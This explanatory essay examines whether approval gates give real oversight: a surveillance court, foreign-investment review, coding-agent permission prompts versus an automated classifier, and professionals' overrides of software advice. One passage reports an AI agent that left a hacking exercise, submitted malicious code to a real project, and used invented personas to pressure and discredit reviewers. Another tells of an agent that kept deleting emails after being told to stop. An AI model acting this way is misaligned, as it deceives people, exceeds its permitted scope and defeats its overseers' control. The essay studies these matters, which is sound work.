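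The court denied eleven of the 33,900 requests. If even 1% of the requests deserved refusal as filed, the court's hit rate was at most about 3%, by the bound h ≤ R/p. So anyone who believes the judges caught most of the bad requests must also believe that hardly any were filed.

### Facts the judge cannot check

The judges rely on the government's word that the facts in an application are true. Since 2001, the FBI has had rules for checking those facts, called the Woods Procedures. The agent on the case must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor must review the file and sign a form. For DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019.

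The auditors found that the FBI had broken the rules in all 29 applications. In four cases it could not find the original file. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support. Their preliminary count was about 20 problems per application.

The Justice Department and the FBI then did their own check and reported 209 errors in 27 of the applications to the court. They deemed four material, meaning the errors could have influenced the judge's decision on probable cause. One application said the target had expressed support for a certain organisation but left out evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

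However carefully a judge read that application, she couldn't have noticed the omission, because the evidence was in the FBI's records. A reviewer who sees only the applicant's account may catch most weak arguments but almost no false or missing facts. Selection before submission is limited in the same way, because applicants who want to avoid a refusal have a strong reason to fix the faults they expect the reviewer to notice, but little reason to recheck a date she can't verify.

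The FBI's supervisors were also a gate, and they could have checked each statement against the file. The auditors found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thorough the supervisors' reviews were, and concluded that the widespread failures raised serious questions about those reviews.

The audit doesn't show that the court should have refused any of the 29 applications. The auditors did not judge how important the errors were or whether the court would have decided differently. The Justice Department said none of the 209 errors affected probable cause, although it was assessing its own applications. The auditors also chose the 29 by judgement from 3,399 applications of this type, so the rest may not have errors at the same rate.

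An earlier Inspector General's report, from December 2019, was more critical of four other applications, all targeting the same person. It concluded that the court had not received complete and accurate information, and that this had affected its ability to meaningfully evaluate probable cause.

### Telling deterrence from ceremony

If the court deters weak requests, signs of this should appear before the final application. Since 2015, a law has required the federal courts' administrators to publish a count that includes some of these signs. The Department of Justice's report on 2025 (2026) gives the courts' figures alongside its own.

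| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance (Justice Department) | Surveillance and search applications, including abandoned drafts (courts) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as proposed | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | no such category | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

The court refused 0% of applications by the first count and 1.2% by the second. It changed or refused 3% by the first count and 39% by the second.

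The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a draft application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not approve it. The three full denials were probably all such drafts, since the government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches and the courts counted 257. A dropped draft is better evidence of deterrence than a high approval rate, because it shows that a judge objected and the applicant gave way. An AI developer's release board could collect similar evidence by recording launches that teams withdrew after an informal warning.

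Applicants also drop drafts for other reasons. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Trump's First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA "Denials"* gives the example of a foreign target who leaves the United States, so the government no longer needs the warrant. According to the article, the courts' figures would count the dropped draft as a denial. Under the Administrative Office's definition, it should count only if the court had already objected, but the public never learns why the government dropped a particular draft.

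Changes to a request can be even more informative than withdrawals, depending on what changed. According to the Administrative Office, a modification can be a new reporting requirement, a shorter period of surveillance or a different description of the target. A partial denial means the judge approved some of the targets, places or methods and refused others. The 15 partial denials are therefore stronger evidence that the court limited what the government could do than most of the 82 modifications are. But an agency that expects the judge to cut back its request can ask for more than it needs.

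When a judge asks for more facts and the government adds them, the application has changed in one of the most useful ways, but the Administrative Office doesn't record a modification unless the court's order also changes. Walton's 24.4% included these additions, so it isn't comparable with the later figures. Lin notes that a critic could still object that 76% of matters went through unchanged.

Another test is how applicants respond when a gate becomes stricter or laxer. If they don't expect a stricter standard, refusals should jump, then fall back as applicants learn the standard and stop submitting what no longer passes. If the gate becomes laxer, the rejection rate may hardly move, but the submissions should get worse. At a ceremonial gate, new demands from the reviewer should not change what people submit.

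In November 2000, the court's judges raised concerns about errors in 75 FBI applications, and the FBI responded the following April by introducing the Woods Procedures. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the court did not deny any application until after 2002, so the judges had changed how the FBI prepared its requests without refusing any. The later audit shows that the FBI often failed to follow its own new rules, as one might expect when the judges had no way to see whether it did.

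The more recent figures are harder to interpret. The courts counted 1,485 applications for surveillance or searches in 2016, 308 in 2024 and 257 in 2025. The court modified 21% of them in 2016 and 2024, and 32% in 2025. Applications fell by more than 80%, which could mean that a stricter court was discouraging weak requests. But the FBI's director also ordered more than 40 corrective actions after the 2019 report, and these may have made agents more careful or made applications more work. The government may also have wanted to watch fewer people.

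Full denials across all types of request rose from nine in 2016 to 26 in 2017. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis, the government may have asked for more than before, the judges may have responded to public criticism, or the way outcomes were classified may have affected the numbers. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to compare the quality of drafts from before and after a known change in the court's demands.

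### Foreign investment, where withdrawals are public

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) publishes more about outcomes short of refusal. This group of government agencies checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it.

From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices of deals that fell under the committee's authority. Presidents issued decisions on nine of them (0.4%), and companies withdrew 555 (about 25%).

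Most withdrawals are not refusals, as the CFIUS annual report for 2025 shows. Companies withdrew 61 of that year's 207 notices but refiled 51 of them, often because they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, the committee either could not find conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the companies would not accept.

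The president prohibited two deals in 2025, or 1% of notices. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) adds the seven deals abandoned over security, for a total of nine effective blocks, or 4.3% of notices. The share of deals blocked is probably higher, because a deal that companies withdraw and refile counts as two notices. Companies refiled 37 notices within the year, so there were only about 170 separate deals, and the committee or the president stopped about 5% of them.

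The committee also adopted conditions for 25 notices. It cleared the deal in only 15 of these cases, subject to an agreement or order. Most of the others concerned deals that the companies were already abandoning. The conditions can be demanding. Some require a company to keep certain facilities in the United States or to appoint a government-approved security officer.

These figures are better evidence of real oversight than the surveillance court's approval rate, because they show companies giving up deals after the committee objected. They can't show whether those deals were dangerous, and they leave out investors who never made an offer because they expected a refusal.

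There were two presidential prohibitions in both 2024 and 2025, but Clifford Chance's count of effective blocks rose from six to nine. The share of notices that the committee cleared with conditions fell from 7.7% to 7.2%, after halving the year before. Clifford Chance links the low figure to the Trump administration's policy of avoiding complex, long-term conditions. If the committee is less willing to attach conditions, it may block some deals that it would once have cleared with them. But the firm also suggests that companies may have notified the committee of more sensitive deals in 2025, in which case blocks could have risen even if the committee was no stricter.

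## Do people who approve AI agents' actions actually check them?

The surveillance court's judges had about 250 final applications to decide in 2025. A developer who works with an AI coding agent may get that many requests for approval in a few days, with no staff lawyer to point out their weaknesses. Like the judges, she approves nearly all of them. But researchers have tested reviewers like her, and not the judges, by showing them a request that clearly deserved refusal.

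### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. When a developer asks one to fix a failing test, the model may ask to read a file, edit it or run a command in the shell, a text interface that can make the computer do almost anything. The software around the model receives each request before carrying it out. In Anthropic's Claude Code, this software reads and searches files without asking the developer, because those actions can't change anything. For most other actions, it used to show her the command or edit by default and wait for her answer. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default reviewer instead.

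A developer who still gets prompts can approve the action once, tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuse. After a refusal, the model usually tries something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that agents are designed to do this. For example, a developer who refuses a command that deletes a folder may next see one that empties it. If she refuses that too, the log contains two refusals over the same disagreement.

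The rejection rate also leaves out the many actions for which the developer never saw a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

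Once a developer has exempted her routine commands, the prompts she still gets should be more doubtful, so we might expect her to refuse more of them. But the 97% approval rate covers only people who kept at least some of the checks, which leaves out those who find prompts most annoying.

### What the trial added

Users might approve 97% of prompts because nearly all the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those actions were not Claude Code prompts, and an action can deserve refusal even if it can be undone. Still, the figure suggests that dangerous commands may be rare enough to explain the approval rate. To find out whether users read the prompts, a researcher has to know that a particular command is bad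 and see whether users approve it.

Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier flagged 937 (89%) of the same commands.

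Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the comparison are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how often testers caught what the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 5%, compared with almost 15% of those it blocked. If testers and the classifier made mistakes independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that fooled the classifier were probably harder for people too, so a human check after the classifier adds even less than the 13.6% suggests.

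The sampling error on that 13.6% is small, about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger worry. A developer who could lose a week of her own work has more reason to read commands than a tester does, although testers who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Real developers probably do somewhat better when a command threatens their own files, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

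Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate an average but not to show how much individual testers differ. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and would refuse every time, or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An organisation should assign approvals to the careful people in the first case, but would have to change the job in the second because nobody is consistently careful. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would have distinguished the two cases.

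The decline over a session, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, has a similar weakness. No tester saw more than one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the command. If it chose at random by number of prompts, the decline is good evidence of fatigue. If it chose by elapsed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include most of the fast clickers, who may have been careless from the start.

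It doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands either, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. If they refused about 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do with prompts in general, then late in a session they were doing barely better than refusing at random, with refusals of 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones.

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It published the trial in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default, and said the classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic was more guarded in its earlier engineering post, where it said that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These positions can fit together, since checking a few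 important commands is a different job from answering prompts all day.

These doubts make the exact figure uncertain, but it would have to be far off for most people to be checking. If real developers rejected clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them. To match the classifier, they would have to reject them more than six times as often as the testers.

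### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison avoids the artificial setting by using real work. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

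This comparison is observational, and people may choose manual approval because the work is risky. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer interviews on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses the classifier. When a session touches live infrastructure, he switches it off and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, the manual group will contain more sessions in which serious harm is possible.

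The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions end in serious harm under either kind of review. Suppose also that the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 classifier sessions, including all six harmful ones each time, perhaps because classifier sessions run longer and contain more actions. The harm rates among flagged sessions would then be 6% and 2.4%, and the classifier would look more than twice as safe even though the harm rate across all sessions was the same. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates, so this comparison should count for much less than the trial.

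### Why people approve what they would refuse on reflection

One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. Another term, approval fatigue, describes the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful as they used agents more. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes didn't review the action at all when a deadline was close. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Software that treats 20 approvals as a sign that the user wants fewer checks may therefore be wrong, because the user may just be tired.

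*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even developers who carefully review an agent's code often approve some of its actions without checking them closely. Of the 203 users of coding agents surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Reviewing the code does not reveal everything the agent did, because some actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code.

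Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve without close review may run into more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not know how closely they read.

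Many approval prompts give people little to check. Of the 290 reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that told users too little, and 80 involved users who had switched prompts off. The paper gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. A developer could read every word of that prompt in two seconds, and reading it more carefully wouldn't help unless she opened the file. A low hit rate can therefore result from poorly designed prompts as well as inattentive reviewers, although this explanation applies less to Anthropic's testers, since their commands were clearly dangerous.

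People approving an agent's actions are probably also more likely to miss harmful ones when those are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag, missed it more often when targets were rare. People who almost never find a target come to expect none, and may stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty responses that people would correct if they could. Someone who approves an agent's command often can't correct the mistake in time, because the command usually runs straight away.

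Habituation depends on how many prompts someone has answered, while the rare-target effect depends on what share of them are dangerous. Anthropic's trial can't separate the two, because a tester who met her one dangerous command after 60 prompts had both answered more prompts and seen a longer run of harmless ones than a tester who met it after five. An experiment could separate them by keeping the number of prompts fixed and changing how many are dangerous.

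*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a high-frequency comparison. Participants who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They therefore rejected about 27% of all actions but still allowed about 40% of the ones they should have stopped.

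A hit rate of 60% is far above 13.6%, as the rare-target effect would predict. But Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, read descriptions in plain language and judged everyday matters like spending $12 on travel insurance. Any of these could explain the difference. One of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was so innocuous that 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without it, the hit rate rises to about 68%.

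Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read the ones that remain. In Yan's study, another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but when a prompt showed them an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison isn't clean, because these participants saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Sessions were also too short for much fatigue to build up.

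### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user has to finish her own task while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over months she also writes less code herself and loses some of the skill she would need to spot a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators get less practice as a system becomes more capable and so are less ready when it fails.

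They add that developers may train agents on signals such as user approval. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour plans that tired people accept. The rejection rate would fall, and the company could easily conclude that its agent had improved.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's trial supports the claim about shortcuts within a session, though with the doubts already described. The claim about lost skills rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of work and on people's own accounts. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, a task quite different from approving shell commands. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't show that any deployed agent has gone through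 it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent asks for permission to act, and its user has to keep track of a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, and some evidence suggests that experienced users do adapt.

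### Plans, interruptions and a refused contribution

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they can't be approving everything on reflex. They reject 3% of individual commands, and part of the difference may lie in what each screen shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of edits give reviewers the most information, while single-line commands, which make up most approval prompts, give the least. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which developers who inspect line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

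Most plan rejections probably have little to do with safety. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% shows that users read plans closely enough to notice when they want something else, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked. An agent may also later run commands that weren't in the plan.

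Interruptions are a more serious challenge to the pessimistic view that people don't check agents' actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step in advance. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

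If this is right, a rejection rate can miss most oversight. A user who has turned on automatic approval sees no prompts and so rejects nothing, but may still stop the agent three times in an afternoon. Interruptions should therefore be counted as well as rejections.

The 9% may not measure vigilance. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, and may have interrupted more from the beginning. They may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, with more to go wrong in each turn. The common reasons for interrupting were also mundane. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of five reasons does not include stopping something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have had that effect.

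Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and the damage takes time. A user can stop an agent halfway through a bad redesign and undo it, but it's too late to interrupt once a command has sent her passwords to a stranger. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm first, and kept going when she told it to stop. Many users aren't watching. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. One of his agents worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. He could review its code when he woke up, but he couldn't have interrupted it while he was asleep.

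The best-known case of a person refusing an agent involved a different kind of approval. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, but the change takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise and proposed malicious code to a real project. The agent invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

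This was a real test of the reviewer, because the submission certainly deserved refusal and the applicant was trying hard to deceive them. The maintainer had advantages that a developer answering an agent's prompts does not. A pull request shows the whole change and can stay open for days without holding up work on the maintainer's own computer. The proposal also came from a stranger, whereas a developer chose the agent and has probably seen it do good work all morning.

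According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the maintainer also had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned that the pull request contained code for installing malware. The agent then used another false account to try to discredit him. Because the review was public, someone with no official role could act as a second reviewer, which can't happen when an approval prompt appears only on one person's screen.

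We can't estimate from one refusal how often reviewers catch malicious contributions. We don't know how many other maintainers have accepted without noticing, and an attack that succeeds quietly is less likely to reach the news. AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The case does refute the strongest pessimistic claim, that people can no longer stop a capable agent. It also suggests that review conditions matter a great deal, including how much the reviewer sees, how long she has and whether anyone else is looking.

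### Do the classifier's own refusals show that it works?

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by letting the classifier decide. It is then an open question whether the classifier's refusals are real oversight, as it was with the developers' approvals. Anthropic offers the figure of 10% of sessions at Gusto as evidence of "real work". According to Vorwerck, that figure comes from an analysis by one of Gusto's own teams.

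False alarms alone could explain why 10% of Gusto's sessions had at least one refusal, if a typical session contained 26 harmless actions. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's actions, a session with ten harmless actions has a 4% chance of at least one refusal, and a session with 100 has a 33% chance. If Gusto's sessions are short, most of the 10% must come from something other than ordinary false alarms, perhaps dangerous commands. If they are long, false alarms alone should have caused more refusals than that, so the classifier must be raising fewer false alarms at Gusto than at Anthropic. Neither company has published the number of actions per session, so we can't tell from the 10% whether the classifier catches a great deal or nothing.

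The Gusto engineer who switches to manual checks for live infrastructure said the classifier's refusals were justified because the agent was drifting from his request. His account is better evidence than the percentage because he looked at what the classifier had refused, but it is one person's memory of a few cases.

Gusto could settle much of this by reading a random sample of the blocked actions and counting how many its engineers would not have wanted. Suppose one refusal in ten was justified and no session had more than one refusal. The classifier would then have stopped something bad in 1% of sessions. Whether that improved on human review would depend on how the engineers would have responded to a prompt. If they were like Anthropic's testers, they would have approved most of those actions, so even these few blocks would have prevented harm. The engineers might not have seen a prompt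 at all, because Anthropic says permission fatigue had been pushing them towards skipping the checks entirely.

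## What do override rates show when professionals review AI advice?

Doctors, clerks and judges who work with AI mostly review its advice. A program classifies a heart sound or an unemployed person, and the professional accepts the answer or overrides it. A high override rate may be a sign of scrutiny in one department and of neglect in another, because an override can add a check or remove one. A radiologist who distrusts a program's all-clear adds a check by looking at the scan again, while a doctor who clicks past a warning that her patient is allergic to penicillin removes one.

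### Safety warnings that doctors mostly override

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and displays an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high or two drugs may interact. Many of these programs use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but researchers have studied them for more than twenty years and have often judged whether each override was right.

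*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. When researchers checked the overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study and the kind of alert.

A very high override rate can be mostly a good sign, as it was at one hospital in Seoul. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 alerts in the hospital's emergency department.

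| | Alert relevant to the patient (28) | Alert irrelevant (354) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor overrode it** | 15 | 340 |
| **Doctor followed it** | 13 | 8 |
| **Response could not be judged** | 0 | 6 |

Doctors in Seoul overrode 93% of 382 alerts. They made the right decision 353 times (92%), whereas following every alert would have been right only 28 times (7%). Yet they also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* attributes such misses to the habit of overriding false alerts. The doctors hadn't stopped reading the alerts altogether, since they overrode the irrelevant ones more often, 96% of the time.

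These percentages are rough. Park and colleagues deliberately studied 20 kinds of alert that doctors often override. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so the true rate could easily be 40% or 65% rather than 54%. The three reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate.

The study also found that the hospital's log overstated how often alerts stopped orders. The researchers had chosen 182 of the 382 cases because the log showed that the doctor had changed or dropped the order after the alert. When they read the records, they found that the doctor had gone ahead after all in at least 155 of the 182, often by placing the same order again within 48 hours.

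Doctors are right to override some kinds of alert more often than others. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and judged only 29% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors had overridden 60% of the interaction warnings and 78% of the kidney warnings, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 39 points between the shares judged appropriate. Both samples favoured doctors who overrode often, so neither override rate describes doctors in general.

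Judgements about whether an override was appropriate also have weaknesses. The reviewers accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed the doctors had done so. Still, the judgements do seem to be related to harm. In one intensive care study, reviewers found potential or definite harm from drugs after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

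The override rate also depends on how hard the software makes it to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Part of the difference arises because the hospital uses the mandatory level for more serious problems. But the hospital could raise or lower its overall override rate by moving a few kinds of alert to a different level, without any change in how carefully doctors review alerts.

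### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to divide unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and an algorithm calculated a profile from 24 items of data. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, were excluded from most forms of help and had no right of appeal.

The counsellor could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports labour ministry figures showing that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had done it at least once. The two figures are consistent, since the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two changes each. The low rate can't be explained by counsellors not knowing how to change a profile or being unable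 to, because about half of them had done it.

The algorithm was poor, so the low override rate is hard to attribute to its accuracy. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the designers had used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions rather than to their results. These flaws don't show how many people were put in the wrong profile. If at least 5% were, then by the bound h ≤ R/p, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of the mistakes.

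Counsellors also had reasons not to change a profile. They had to type a justification for any change, which took time and which the ministry could inspect, and the software reminded them that it recorded every change. Accepting a profile required no explanation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The ministry had made disagreeing with the software much harder than agreeing, so the rate of changes was a less reliable measure of whether staff were exercising judgement.

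The 0.58% nevertheless understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because they could do so before the algorithm ran. The form offered 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to get work, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure the person was assigned to the third profile whatever the score. If a counsellor did this through the answers she entered, the ministry's statistics would show that she agreed with the computer, even though she had decided the outcome herself. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but worked around it without openly correcting it.

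The changes did not necessarily all benefit the unemployed. The ministry's training material told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. Some of the 0.58% may therefore be cases in which a counsellor took help away because they suspected the person of lying to get it.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. By that time, according to AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres had said profiling was useless in their daily work. This dissatisfaction had not shown up in their override rate.

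### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The time reviewers spend on each case can answer some questions that a low override rate leaves open. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a well-known example at the American health insurer. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company considered acceptable for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

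Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and that the software only matches codes and involves no AI. The kind of software that produced the list makes little difference to judging the doctors' review.

The 1.2 seconds is an average, so doctors may have spent longer on some cases than others. A doctor who read one file in a hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 unopened would have the same average. But at most 1% of files could have had two minutes, and at most 4% could have had 30 seconds. The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials.

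This limit holds regardless of how good the software was, so the low override rate can't be explained by doctors reading each file and finding the software right. The time figure shows that the software made almost all the decisions, but it doesn't show that the denials were wrong, because a simple comparison of codes may give the right answer without a doctor's help.

Average times longer than Cigna's prove much less. Polish profiling interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all. That seems likely, but the average is too long to prove it.

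### An AI for heart sounds that got steadily worse

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), using an AI meant to recognise abnormal heart sounds. They describe their 48 German-speaking participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

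Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with the AI's recommendation on screen. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine out of ten were right in the first block of ten recordings, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired the sounds with pictures of sound waves from other recordings, as an extra clue that something was broken.

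Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and these initial answers did not get significantly worse. This suggests that the later recordings weren't harder and that people weren't simply tired. From the second block on, accuracy was lower with the AI's advice than without it.

Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, the 58% is also the share of wrong advice that participants overrode. They agreed with the other 42%, though they would have made some of those mistakes on their own. The 42% is within the range found in older research that *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites, in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

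After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 said they had noticed when asked directly whether the system had changed. After ten wrong answers in a row, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

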